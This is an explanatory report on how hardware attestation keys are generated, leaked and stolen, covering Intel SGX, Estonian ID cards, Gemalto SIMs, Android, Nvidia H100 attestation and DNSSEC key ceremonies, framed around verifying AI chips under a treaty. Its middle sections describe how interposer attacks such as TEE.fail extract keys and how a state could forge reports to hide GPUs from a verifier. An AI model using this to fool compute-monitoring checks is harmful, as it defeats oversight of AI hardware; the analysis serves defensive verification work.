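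The Root Provisioning Key comes from outside the processor. According to *Key Derivation*, part of Morphisms' guide to confidential computing, a hardware security module at a secure offline Intel facility generates it at random, and Intel keeps all these keys in secure databases. Intel needs the copies to recognise its own processors later. A diagram from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, shows the processor deriving a provisioning key from the root secret and proving to Intel's provisioning service that it has this key. The processor then obtains an attestation key, which it stores in encrypted form.

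The Root Seal Key protects data that a processor encrypts for its own later use. According to a 2016 Intel paper on SGX provisioning and attestation, the key is created during processor manufacturing and Intel does not keep a copy. A user named essencejay cited the paper on Intel's forum and asked who the "manufacturer" was, since Intel makes its own processors. The reply confirmed that it was Intel and repeated that Intel does not keep the key.

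If Intel's databases leak or a government orders Intel to hand them over, someone with a copy of a processor's Root Provisioning Key could probably pose as that processor to the provisioning service and obtain an attestation key. They should not be able to decrypt what the processor has already stored, provided that the Root Seal Key exists only on the chip.

The forum reply adds little to the paper, because both rest on Intel's word. Intel's claim that it keeps no copies of the Root Seal Keys is plausible, since it has no obvious use for them and a database of them would be a liability. But examining the processor can't confirm the claim, because a key works the same way whether or not Intel has a copy.

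Stronger evidence would have to come from the design and the factory. A circuit description could show that the number goes straight from a generator to the fuses, with no route off the chip. Independent engineers could inspect the test programs and the equipment's network connections, and watch the line in operation. These checks would make secret copying harder and riskier, but only for the equipment and days examined. They could not prove that nobody had ever made a copy, though a single leaked key would be enough to disprove Intel's claim.

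### Shared keys on the Estonian identity card

The Estonian identity card shows how key injection can go wrong and how an outsider can detect it. Estonians use the card's private keys to access online services, make legally binding signatures and vote online in national elections. Anyone who copies those keys can do the same in the cardholder's name.

Estonian identity cards were supposed to generate their own keys, but Parsovs (2020) found in *Estonian Electronic Identity Card* that the manufacturer had generated some keys outside the cards. In several cases it had put the same private key into cards belonging to different people, who could then impersonate each other.

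Parsovs discovered the flaws without access to the factory, by analysing certificates from Estonia's public repository. If two cards' certificates contain the same public key, the cards also have the same private key. Two cards with working random number generators would practically never generate the same key independently, so a duplicate suggests either a copied key or a very poor generator.

A separate manufacturing flaw corrupted some of the public keys in the certificates. These were RSA keys, in which the public key contains a large number n, the product of two secret primes:

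n = p × q

RSA is secure because nobody can feasibly recover the primes p and q from their product n. If an error changes a few digits of n, the result is a more or less arbitrary large number, which may have many small factors and be easy to factor completely. Anyone who does so can calculate a private key that matches the certificate. Parsovs reports that this happened with one card.

In that case the corrupted key was a public key, which doesn't need to be kept secret. If the error arose before the certificate was issued, checking the request's own signature would have caught it, because the card's private key no longer matched the corrupted public key. Caliptra's requests carry such a signature, as well as a MAC that would also reveal a changed digit.

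The evidence for the shared keys is unusually strong because anyone with the certificates can repeat the comparison. But if the manufacturer had generated a key outside the card, put it into only one card and kept a copy, the comparison would have missed it because the repository would have shown no duplicate.

### The reported theft of SIM keys from Gemalto

A SIM card shares a secret key with the mobile operator, which uses it to recognise the card and encrypt calls. The card's manufacturer usually has to send the operator a copy of the key, and that copy could be stolen on the way even if the factory never leaks one.

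On 19 February 2015 the news website The Intercept reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ had hacked Gemalto, the world's largest SIM manufacturer, in 2010 and 2011 (Mok, *Gemalto hacking shows that NSA and GCHQ are not shy about targeting*, 2015). The report drew on documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden (DW, *Gemalto admits it NSA/GCHQ hack*, 2015). In a 2010 slide, GCHQ claimed to have planted malware on several Gemalto machines and said it believed it had the company's entire network (Softpedia, *Gemalto Finds No Evidence of NSA GCHQ Stealing SIM Keys*).

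Gemalto (2015) published its findings six days after the report. It concluded that an operation by the two agencies "probably happened" but disputed the extent:

- In June 2010 it had noticed someone trying to spy on the office network at a French site. In July, somebody had sent malware to one of its customers in emails that appeared to come from Gemalto.
- The intruders had reached only the office networks, which did not hold SIM keys.
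- The agencies had aimed at keys on their way between suppliers and operators. Gemalto's secure transfer system was already standard by then, with rare exceptions.
- Only 38 of the 1,719 key exchanges in one of the leaked tables, or 2%, came from SIM suppliers.
- It had never sold cards to four of the twelve operators named in the documents, including a Somali one that had reportedly lost 300,000 keys.

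The Intercept then quoted security researchers who thought that Gemalto had greatly understated the attack, according to Windows Central's *Gemalto denies 'massive theft' of SIM card encryption keys*. Their scepticism is reasonable, because Gemalto had a commercial interest in the answer and was searching records more than four years old for traces of two very capable agencies. It could show that its monitoring had detected no breach of the inner networks, but not that none took place. The GCHQ slide is not conclusive either, since it records what the agency believed.

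Gemalto's argument about transit is more convincing, partly because it fits the agencies' account. According to the leaked documents, the method failed where operators exchanged keys securely, for example in Pakistani networks. Gemalto confirmed that its Pakistani customers used the secure system at the time. So encryption in transit appears to have worked, but companies that didn't use it were exposed.

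### Leaked Android attestation keys

Android phones use attestation to show an app's provider that a key is inside the phone's secure hardware. For years manufacturers installed the attestation key at the factory, with a certificate that led back to a root key held by Google, as Android Police explains.

Some of these keys now circulate online. Guardsquare (2026), a company that sells protection for mobile apps, reports that people load them into modified versions of Android so that the phone can pass attestation as if its software and hardware were intact. It also says that manufacturers leaked some of the keys, knowingly or not. Guardsquare has a commercial interest in reporting this kind of tampering, but little reason to invent the manufacturers' role.

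In the Android Developers guide *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, Google tells app developers to check every certificate in the chain against a list of revoked keys. This lets apps reject a leaked key once Google has learned of the leak. If a manufacturer put the same key into many phones, revoking it also makes the genuine phones fail the check.

Google announced a different system in March 2022. The reason it gave, as quoted by Venafi, was to relieve manufacturers of managing secret keys in the factory and to make trust in a device easier to restore after a flaw. The system, called Remote Key Provisioning, works in outline as follows:

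1. The phone's secure hardware has its own key pair. At the factory, the manufacturer reads out the public key and registers it with Google.
2. Once the phone is in use, it generates attestation keys and asks Google's server to certify them.
3. The server checks that the request comes from a registered phone and sends the certificates over the internet.
4. The certificates expire, and the phone requests new ones. The Android Developers Blog (2022) gives their lifetime as generally up to two months.

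A leaked attestation key is therefore useful for weeks rather than for the life of the phone. XDA Developers' *Google's Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* also reports that Google cannot link an attestation key to the phone that requested it. This protects the phone owner's privacy but would not suit a verifier who has to count individual chips.

The transition is still incomplete in 2026. According to Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?*, Google introduced a new root certificate alongside the old one in February. Since 10 April, phones with remote provisioning have used only the new root. But Bayton notes that phones with factory-installed keys depend on the old one, and advises companies to test their systems with both. A company that wants to serve owners of older phones must therefore keep accepting the old root, along with any leaked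 factory key that Google has not yet revoked.

### Collecting public keys at the factory

The Estonian and Android cases suggest that a factory should collect public keys and never handle private ones. If each device generates its own key pair and releases only the public key, the factory cannot put one private key into two devices by mistake, and an intruder in its database finds no key that can sign a report. This rule would not have helped Gemalto's customers, because a SIM card and its operator must hold the same secret, but a chip that signs attestation reports does not need to share its private key.

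Even with this rule, the factory has the hard problem of correctly recording which public key came from which genuine chip. If a dishonest employee adds a key generated on a laptop to the list, verifiers will accept the laptop as a genuine chip.

Caliptra and OpenTitan protect this record with MACs, which outsiders cannot easily check. Anyone who has the key needed to verify a MAC can also forge requests, so outsiders who aren't given the key have to trust the manufacturer's HSM. They similarly have to trust Google's database, since Google's system counts a phone as genuine if its public key is listed there.

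After delivery, OpenTitan lets a chip's owner issue their own certificate and use it as the root for later attestation. OpenTitan expects these owners to keep a registry linking each chip's original identity to its new one, so that they can act if the manufacturer later revokes a certificate. Once a chip is enrolled, the owner can recognise it each time it attests. But the first enrolment relies on the manufacturer's certificate, so it is as vulnerable to a forged identity as the registration of Caliptra's local identity.

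Publishing the certificates would also let outsiders search them for duplicate keys and malformed numbers. Parsovs could do this with Estonia's certificates because they were in a public repository. Outsiders could also compare the number of certificates with the number of chips the manufacturer claims to have made. They would still need an independent count of the chips, because a manufacturer that issued extra certificates could inflate its production figures to match.

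## Stolen attestation keys and forged reports

Someone who steals a chip's attestation key can use any computer to sign false reports. How useful those reports are depends on which key was stolen and what the verifier checks. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip for AI, is a useful example because outside researchers have worked out most of its attestation process.

### Nvidia's attestation chain

Nvidia's H100 is a GPU, a chip used to train and run AI models. Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100* describes it as the first AI accelerator with comprehensive confidential computing, which keeps a customer's code and data hidden from whoever operates the machine. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed how attestation works on the H100, using Nvidia's patents and open-source drivers and messages they intercepted on a server with eight H100s.

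1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a Device Identity Key into the GPU's fuses and certifies the matching public key. Only a security processor inside the GPU can access the private key.
2. When the GPU starts, it mixes a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key. The Device Identity Key signs a certificate for this key.
3. The verifier collects five certificates. The GPU supplies the Attestation and Device Identity Certificates, and the driver supplies the Provisioner, Model and Root Certificates. The verifier replaces the Root Certificate with its own copy, in case somebody has tampered with the driver.
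4. The verifier checks the signatures up to the root and asks Nvidia's online service whether it has revoked any of the certificates.
5. The GPU signs an attestation report with 64 records. Each contains the hash of a measured component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
6. The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed reference values for that firmware and driver, and compares them with the report.

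The signatures form this chain:

Root → Model → Provisioner → Device Identity → Attestation → report

The Provisioner's private key is the issuer key, so anyone who holds it can certify new GPUs. Gu and colleagues do not say whether the fused secret in step 2 is the Device Identity Key itself or a separate value. Either way, a thief with the Device Identity Key can generate his own attestation key and sign a certificate for it.

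The revocation check in step 4 depends on a live connection to Nvidia. According to Nvidia's *API Documentation*, the service gives the status of device certificates in real time, and including a nonce in the request is optional. Without a nonce, whoever controls the network could replay an answer saved before the revocation until that answer expires. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results of the check, including whether the nonce matched and why Nvidia revoked a certificate. If Nvidia has only put the certificate on hold, the result includes a warning, and the verifier needs a policy for that case. Intel's attestation service offers the option of running the checking software locally, but Intel notes that the local software still depends on Nvidia for reference values and certificate status.

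### What Nvidia has published about the fused key

According to the public descriptions, each GPU has its own private key, which Nvidia burns into fuses at production, and Nvidia's certificate authority certifies the matching public key. The descriptions don't specify whether the chip generates the key or a factory machine injects it. Nvidia does not appear to have published whether anyone keeps a copy of the private key, how it guards the issuer keys, or how many GPUs each issuer has certified.

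Nvidia has documented the issuers for a different product, the TPMs in its network switches. A root authority certifies an intermediate authority at Nvidia's headquarters, and the intermediate authority certifies a separate issuer for each manufacturing facility. The name "Provisioner" in the GPU chain suggests a similar arrangement, but the document does not cover GPUs.

Gu and colleagues list the lack of public specifications first among the obstacles to their work. They could not determine which part of the H100 produces the attestation report, because Nvidia's engineers named one internal processor in a talk and the company's patents name another. When they scanned the GPU's control registers in confidential mode, 1,042 fields still returned values. Nvidia has not publicly documented what each register does.

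### Three thefts in a fleet of 100,000 chips

Suppose a state has declared 100,000 GPUs under a treaty, and a foreign verifier expects a report from each. The state wants to use some of the GPUs for forbidden work while the verifier receives reports that look normal.

| Stolen key | What the state can do | What would limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| One Device Identity Key | Forge any report from that one chip | Counting each identity only once |
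| Issuer key | Invent any number of chips | A trustworthy list of genuine public keys |
| Firmware signing key | Run altered firmware on all 100,000 genuine chips | Measurement of the firmware by code that the state cannot change |

With one Device Identity Key, the state can hide one chip in 100,000 if the verifier counts each identity once. If nobody checks for duplicates, the state can use the same key to forge reports for any number of machines. In the process Gu and colleagues describe, the verifier runs inside the customer's virtual machine and checks the GPU assigned to it. To find duplicates, somebody would have to collect the device certificates from the whole fleet and compare them.

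Counting identities also removes most of the benefit of destroying a chip to get its key. Gu and colleagues note that opening a modern GPU's package to probe it carries a high risk of permanent damage. A state that wrecks a GPU can sign reports for it, but no longer has a working GPU to hide. To hide 1,000 working chips, it needs the keys of 1,000 chips that survive. Keys copied at the factory are much more useful, because copying damages nothing and a complete set would cover the entire fleet.

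A state with a stolen issuer key can create GPUs that exist only as software. It could buy 100,000 GPUs, send 10,000 to a secret site, and replace them in its declaration with 10,000 invented identities running on ordinary servers. Their certificates would pass every check up to Nvidia's root. To detect them, the verifier needs a list of the real chips' public keys. Serial numbers are not enough, because the state can issue a certificate that combines a real chip's serial number with the state's own public key. If the verifier recorded the public keys before the theft, the state cannot replace them, and can use the stolen issuer key only for chips it declares later.

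A thief who has a firmware signing key doesn't need to forge chip identities, because they can sign firmware that makes genuine chips send false reports. On the H100, the GPU's boot ROM checks the signature on the first firmware, and so does an external Microchip controller if the board has one. The controller's check helps against a stolen key only if it relies on another key that the thief doesn't have.

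Altered firmware has a different hash, so the verifier can detect it if unaltered code measures it before it runs. But if the altered firmware collects the measurements itself, it can report Nvidia's reference values instead. Outsiders don't know for certain which processor produces the H100's report, so they can't tell which firmware an attacker would have to replace. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a safeguard in ConnectX-8 network cards. Two of the card's certificates contain hashes of its hardware configuration and firmware, which gives the verifier evidence besides the measurement report.

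### WireTap and TEE.fail

No published research appears to describe extracting a Device Identity Key from an Nvidia GPU. But in 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and van Schaik LLC recovered attestation keys from Intel server processors, and those keys were enough to defeat checks on Nvidia GPUs as well.

The researchers used an interposer, a device placed between a processor and its memory that records the data passing through. Server processors encrypt this data, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same place in memory always produces the same ciphertext. An observer who sees a ciphertext recur there knows the value has recurred and can gradually match ciphertexts to values. Intel's earlier version of SGX for PCs did not have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel changed the encryption for servers to protect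 up to a terabyte.

The researchers' first attack, WireTap, recovered an SGX attestation key. According to Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), WireTap is limited to third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory, as is Battering RAM, an interposer attack by a separate group.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. They attacked Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5 server processors. Intel's notice also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as affected. The researchers report that their equipment, built with second-hand parts and simple soldering tools, cost under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000.

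Chuang and colleagues recovered the Provisioning Certification Key from Intel machines. This key certifies the keys that sign reports for SGX and for Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which protect a whole virtual machine instead of a single program. With it, they could sign any SGX or TDX report, even if no protected program or virtual machine had produced it. Intel assessed the machines as fully up to date, so even a verifier that required the latest updates would have accepted the forgeries.

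The result for AMD was narrower. On Zen 5, the researchers extracted signing keys from software inside a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP, despite a recent AMD feature meant to hide ciphertext. This broke the confidentiality that SEV-SNP is meant to provide, but they do not report recovering AMD's attestation key. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from both Intel TDX and SEV-SNP, but this appears to be a mistake. Shen and Qin, too, mention a recovered attestation secret only for Intel.

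Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's GPU attestation without an Nvidia key. The GPU's protection relies on a protected virtual machine on the CPU, the server's main processor, according to an article by Nvidia's engineers in ACM Queue. The researchers forged the CPU's report and presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own. They could then run GPU workloads with no protection. They demonstrated this against applications built on dstack, a toolkit for running software under TDX.

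In another test, the researchers took a private key directly from an SGX enclave belonging to the Secret blockchain network and used it to obtain the network's master key. They did not have to target Intel's attestation software, so better protection for the attestation keys would not have stopped them.

### The vendors' position and the state that owns the data centre

In its notice, Intel maintained its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says that, for the same reason, it plans no mitigations.

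This position is defensible for an ordinary cloud service, where the customer fears software attacks from other tenants or a rogue administrator, and the cloud company has locked buildings and a reputation to protect. But it still has gaps. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers behind both attacks, pointed out in Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) that users do not know where the hardware is. The article adds that it is unclear whether governments could compel cloud companies to attack their own machines.

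Physical attacks are treated as out of scope on the assumption that the machines' owner is on the verifier's side. Under a treaty, the owner is the adversary, because the party that guards the building is also the one under inspection. A state that runs its own data centre does not have to compel anyone or get past guards, and it can work on the machines for as long as it likes. A forged report also serves its interests, whereas a cloud company would usually lose customers over one.

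A state could also manage the extraction at scale. With eight GPUs per server, as in Gu and colleagues' machine, 100,000 GPUs fill 12,500 servers. If the verifier checked that every server had its own CPU identity, hiding 10,000 GPUs would mean repeating the extraction on 1,250 servers. That would take a lot of labour, but the equipment is cheap and reusable. If the verifier did not check for duplicates, the state would need to perform the extraction on only one server.

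Recent designs for checking AI work share the vendors' assumption. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) use TDX and the H100 in *PAL\*M* to let a developer prove to a regulator how it trained or tested a model. They formally verified their protocol and measured an overhead of under 11% for common operations. They assume that the H100's hardware is trustworthy, and exclude interposers and physical GPU swaps from their threat model. The proof is sound within those limits, but a regulator could rely on it only if someone other than the developer controlled access to the machines.

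Manifold Labs, which rents out GPUs belonging to anonymous owners, has a system that addresses the hostile owner more directly. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Manifold and Intel staff, assumes that the owner has full physical control of the machine but cannot forge attestation signatures. TEE.fail showed that physical control makes forgery possible on the processors the system uses, fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, both of which Intel lists as affected.

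An H100 GPU is harder to attack than a CPU's memory because its own memory sits inside the chip package, where an attacker cannot insert an interposer as easily as on a server's memory modules. Gu and colleagues exclude attacks that open the package from their threat model. The packaging gives the GPU's secrets some protection, but TEE.fail bypassed it without attacking the GPU's memory.

Research on Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, has so far covered speed more than security. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that confidential mode on the B200 slows well-configured AI services by about 1–3% and training on eight GPUs by 10–13%, but they did not audit any security property. Gu and colleagues found signs in Nvidia's driver that Blackwell can start its internal processors in a different order from the H100, so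 their account of the H100 may not apply to Blackwell in every detail. These slowdowns are unlikely to be the reason for rejecting attestation on Blackwell chips, but the public evidence does not show that the chips resist attacks by their owner any better than the H100 does.

### Recovering from a theft

A manufacturer can respond to a stolen key by revoking certificates, releasing firmware that changes the derived keys, or re-registering the chip under a new identity. These measures restore trust in a chip only if it still has, or can obtain, a secret that the thief lacks.

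If somebody steals one GPU's Device Identity Key, Nvidia can revoke the key's certificate. Verifiers then reject both the forged reports and the genuine chip's reports. A new certificate for the same key would not help, because the thief could use it too, and Nvidia cannot change the key in the fuses. The loss of one GPU is tolerable, but Nvidia can't respond until it learns of the theft, and a thief who signs only ordinary-looking reports gives Nvidia no reason to suspect a theft.

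Revoking a stolen issuer key does much more damage. If Nvidia has one issuer per factory for its GPUs, as it does for its switch TPMs, and one factory supplied half of the 100,000 chips, revoking that issuer's key would stop 50,000 genuine GPUs from attesting. Nvidia could certify their public keys again under a new issuer if it had a reliable list of them. This can work because the private keys inside the chips are still secret.

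Firmware updates help when only a derived key has leaked. As in DICE, new firmware changes the H100's attestation key, and the verifier can then refuse reports from the old version. But a thief who knows the fused secret can derive the new key from it and the new measurements. The measurements are not secret, since Nvidia distributes much of the firmware with its drivers. BadFuse defeated AMD's version-bound keys for the same reason.

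TEE.fail shows another limit of updates, even though the researchers did not obtain a fused secret. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it cannot change the memory encryption on current processors through a microcode update. If an update gave a machine a new Provisioning Certification Key, an owner with an interposer could extract that key too.

Re-enrolment would give the chip a new secret the thief has never seen, as Caliptra's local identity does. Over a network, though, a thief with the fused secret could enrol his own computer in the chip's place. An inspector could prevent this by visiting the machine, but Nvidia does not appear to have published a way to give a GPU a second identity after delivery. Nvidia states that it does not support other parties' attestation certificates for its external root-of-trust chips. Even if the GPU had a second identity, a state that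 had extracted the fused secret in its own data centre could extract the new secret after the inspector left.

### Tying a report to a known machine

Since TEE.fail, several groups have tried to establish which physical machine a report comes from. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users could check that the hardware is in a secure cloud facility, or accept reports only from specific CPUs known to be in safe places. They say that several blockchain projects are adding both checks. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure customers that their protected virtual machine is running in a data centre. Intel recommends an approach similar to a list of approved CPUs, in which owners identify the platform certificates they hold to show which machines they control. Customers can then judge how well those machines are physically protected.

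These proposals suit customers of a trustworthy cloud company. The company vouches that certain machines are in its building, and the customer ignores reports from all others. A treaty verifier would get this assurance from the state under inspection. A list of approved chips still helps because it stops invented identities and makes duplicates easy to spot, but a forger with a listed chip's key passes the check.

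Manifold's system ties reports to machines in two further ways. It embeds the GPU's report in the CPU's report, so that the CPU's report also attests to the GPU. It also records the owner's internet address when the virtual machine first attests, accepts later reports only from that address, and requires a new report about every 72 minutes. Both measures make ordinary cheating harder, but an owner who can forge the CPU's report can embed the report of any GPU he has access to. He also controls the network connection that the internet address identifies. Frequent reports do not stop him either, since he can use a stolen key to answer each new challenge.

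An inspector could match a report to a particular chip by going to the machine and sending the challenge directly to the chip, bypassing the owner's network. A correct answer would show that the chip has the key, but would not rule out a second copy elsewhere, which could sign for the chip as soon as the inspector reconnected the network.

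## Key ceremonies: what they prove and what they cannot

An organisation cannot take back a copied key, so it tries to show that nobody had the chance to copy it. For its most important keys, it may hold a key ceremony, a scripted, witnessed and recorded procedure for generating or using a key. The key stays in an HSM, which alone would have prevented leaks like those from MSI and Clevo, where engineers kept private keys as files. The ceremony adds a record that outsiders can examine.

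### The DNSSEC root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into network addresses, and an extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that computers can check the answers. These signatures form a chain that starts with a single root key. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, manages this key through its affiliate PTI, which runs the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). The hardware security modules (HSMs) that store the key are kept at two facilities in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia.

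The DNS root key signs only other keys. Verisign, which maintains the top level of the DNS, uses those operational keys to sign the records. About four times a year, IANA holds a ceremony where it uses the root key to sign the operational keys for a coming quarter.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides the work so that nobody can reach the key alone:

| Role | What the person holds | Restriction |
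|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | A guard key that fits every deposit box | Needs an internal witness to enter the ceremony room |
| Internal witness | Nothing; attests that staff followed the script | Cannot enter the ceremony room alone |
| Equipment-safe controller | The combination of the safe with the HSMs | May not hold the other combination |
| Credentials-safe controller | The combination of the safe with the deposit boxes | May not hold the other combination |
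| Crypto officer | The key to one deposit box, which contains a smartcard | Has no affiliation with ICANN, PTI or Verisign |
| Recovery key share holder | One of seven shares of the key that encrypts the backups | Has no affiliation with ICANN, PTI or Verisign |

A signing ceremony then runs in this order:

1. Staff write the script, and IANA publishes it. For the ceremony of February 2020, Davies (2020), in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*, gave observers a page with the script and a live video stream. Staff also receive Verisign's list of keys to sign, and confirm its hash by phone or another separate channel.
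2. The administrator and an internal witness enter the ceremony room together and escort the others in. Two authorised people must be present as long as anyone is inside.
3. The controllers open the two safes. Each officer opens a deposit box with their own key and the administrator's guard key, and takes out a smartcard in a tamper-evident bag.
4. Three of the facility's seven officers have their cards inserted into the HSM, one after another, which activates it. They must stay until it is off again.
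5. Staff load Verisign's list. Either a Verisign representative reads out the hash, in person or over a loudspeaker, or the signing software checks proof that links the list to the previous one.
6. The HSM signs nine sets of keys, one for each ten-day slot in the quarter. Each signature is valid for 21 days.
7. Staff switch off the HSM, seal it and the cards in signed bags, and return them to the safes. They record the use of the safes in a signed log and archive copies of the ceremony's output at another site.

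A signing ceremony needs at least nine people. External witnesses, who can include auditors, also watch and attest that staff followed the procedure. A separate audit policy, listed in IANA's *Policies and Procedures*, requires that access to the facilities and uses of the private key be traceable.

The officers' PINs add no protection because IANA's public *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the PIN of every card to 11223344. The security comes from keeping the cards in sealed bags behind two locks.

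When IANA creates a new root key, the administrator announces the key's hash to the witnesses. Anyone who attended or watches the recording can later confirm that the published key is the one the HSM produced in that room. Staff then make encrypted backups for both facilities, and couriers carry them in sealed bags. If the chain of custody breaks on the way, IANA must treat the key as compromised and never put it into use.

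### A broken safe and a closed facility

On 11 February 2020, the day before a planned ceremony in El Segundo, routine maintenance showed that one safe's mechanism had failed (IANA, *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed*, 2020). Staff could not reach the material inside. IANA considered moving the ceremony to Culpeper, where it keeps a complete replica of the facility (Davies, *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, 2020).

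IANA decided to repair the safe instead. According to *Update on Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020), it notified the affected organisations and briefed the independent officers on the fault and the proposed repair. The Register (2020) reported that a locksmith then spent two working days drilling out the lock. IANA fitted a new lock and held the ceremony on 16 February, four days late. Its written procedure for a forced opening requires an internal witness, a check of the safe's contents and a signed log entry.

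IANA handled the fault well, and the replica would have kept the system running if the repair had failed. But the repair showed that a skilled person with two undisturbed days can open the safe. The lock delays an intruder, and breaking it leaves evidence, but someone has to check for that evidence to detect the break-in.

The next ceremony departed further from the rules. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, four officers sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN and PTI staff, who acted in their place, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). Only three were needed to activate the HSM, so that day the independent officers could not have stopped the staff from using the key. The staff signed enough keys to last nine months instead of three, which reduced the number of ceremonies that might need the same exception. This was a sensible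 way to keep the DNS working, but it means that anyone who wants to know how many participants were independent has to check the record of each ceremony, not just the threshold in the policy.

### The key change of October 2026

In October 2026, IANA changed the root key for only the second time; the first was in 2018. It had generated a replacement in April 2023 but never put it into service. ICANN says an upgrade to new HSMs then required another new key. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, IANA generated that key, KSK-2024, on 26 April 2024 and imported it at the second facility on 17 July.

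IANA published the new root key on 11 January 2025, according to its *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, can update their trusted root key automatically, but they must see a new key for 30 days before trusting it. By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had adopted the new key.

The new key replaced the old one at 14:00 UTC on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was evaluating reports of some affected systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes two affected systems. An administrator reported that mail servers on older versions of Ubuntu could no longer look up signed domains, so emails were stuck. A router owner found that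 his device's firmware contained only the old key.

IANA plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and delete it at a ceremony in late April, three years after generating its replacement, KSK-2024. The change will have taken that long even though most resolvers could switch keys automatically, which a chip with a fused key hash cannot do.

### Secret sharing

IANA protects the root key with two kinds of threshold. The first requires three officers with smartcards, which are credentials and contain no part of the key. The HSM holds the complete key and its software enforces the three-officer rule, so the rule is only as reliable as the HSM. The second threshold applies to the key that encrypts the backups, which is split into seven recovery shares, any five of which can rebuild it.

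A method called secret sharing produces such pieces. Suppose the secret key is 6 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. All calculations use remainders after division by 11. Someone picks a random multiplier, here 4, and calculates three shares from a straight line:

share(n) = 6 + 4 × n

share(1) = 10, share(2) = 14 → 3, share(3) = 18 → 7

Two points determine a line, so any two people can find where it starts. The first two calculate:

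key = 2 × share(1) − share(2) = 20 − 3 = 17 → 6

One share alone reveals nothing about the key. The person with share 10 knows that the key plus the multiplier leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11, but every possible key from 0 to 10 fits some multiplier. A five-person threshold works the same way, with a curve that takes five points to determine. Real keys are numbers far too large to guess.

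Secret sharing is weakest when the shares are reassembled, because the machine that combines them has the complete key and could keep it. IANA combines the shares in an HSM, so the participants again have to trust that the HSM behaves correctly.

### Threshold signing

In threshold signing, the holders use their shares to produce a signature without ever combining them. It is easiest to see with Schnorr signatures, which are built from simple sums. A single signer with private key x picks a fresh random number r, computes a number e from the message and a public value derived from r, and publishes:

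s = r + e × x

Suppose the first two people from the example want to sign, and e is 5. The key equals 2 × share(1) − share(2), so each can handle one term. They pick the random numbers 4 and 9.

- First person: 4 + 5 × (2 × 10) = 104 → 5
- Second person: 9 − 5 × 3 = −6 → 5
- Sum: 5 + 5 = 10

A single signer with the key 6 and the random number 4 + 9 = 13 → 2 would have got the same result, 2 + 5 × 6 = 32 → 10. The verifier sees an ordinary signature and does not need to know that two people made it. Each person's random number hides their share from the other.

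In this example, somebody still had to know the number 6 before dividing it. Distributed key generation removes that step too, and the hardware design described below uses it.

### Choosing the threshold

A higher threshold makes theft harder and accidental loss more likely. With seven shares and a threshold of t, any t dishonest holders can steal the key, and losing 8 − t shares makes it unrecoverable. The table assumes that each holder has a 5% chance of joining a plot and a 5% chance of losing their share, and that these events are independent.

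| Shares needed out of 7 | Chance that enough holders collude | Lost shares that destroy the key | Chance of that loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 7 | Under 1 in a billion |
| 3 | 0.38% | 5 | 0.0006% |
| 4 | 0.019% | 4 | 0.019% |
| 5 | 0.0006% | 3 | 0.38% |
| 7 | Under 1 in a billion | 1 | 30% |

IANA's two choices fit this pattern. It needs the officers every quarter, so it requires only three, and they can act only inside a guarded facility. It can require five recovery shares because it needs them only in an emergency, and because losing too many would not destroy the root key as long as a working HSM still has it.

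The 5% figures are invented, and the assumption of independence is weaker still. One government could pressure several holders in the same country, or one employer could instruct several who work for it. Seven holders would then give much less protection than the table suggests. IANA's rule that officers come from separate organisations addresses this, but it was not followed at the pandemic ceremony.

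### Rules for certification authorities and payment terminals

Two other industries have written rules for the same problem, and both sets of rules rely on dual control and split knowledge. Dual control means that at least two people must act together to complete a task. Split knowledge means that no one person ever knows the whole key. A procedure can satisfy one requirement without the other. For example, if two people must unlock a terminal together but the complete key then appears on its screen, the procedure has dual control but not split knowledge.

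Certification authorities that vouch for websites follow the Baseline Requirements of the CA/Browser Forum, a body they run with browser makers. To create a new root key, an authority must follow a script. A qualified auditor must watch the whole process, or the authority must record it on video. The auditor then reports on whether the authority followed the script and had proper controls. Auditors also examine the authority's operations every year. If an authority fails, browser makers can remove it from their trusted lists, and it then loses most of its business.

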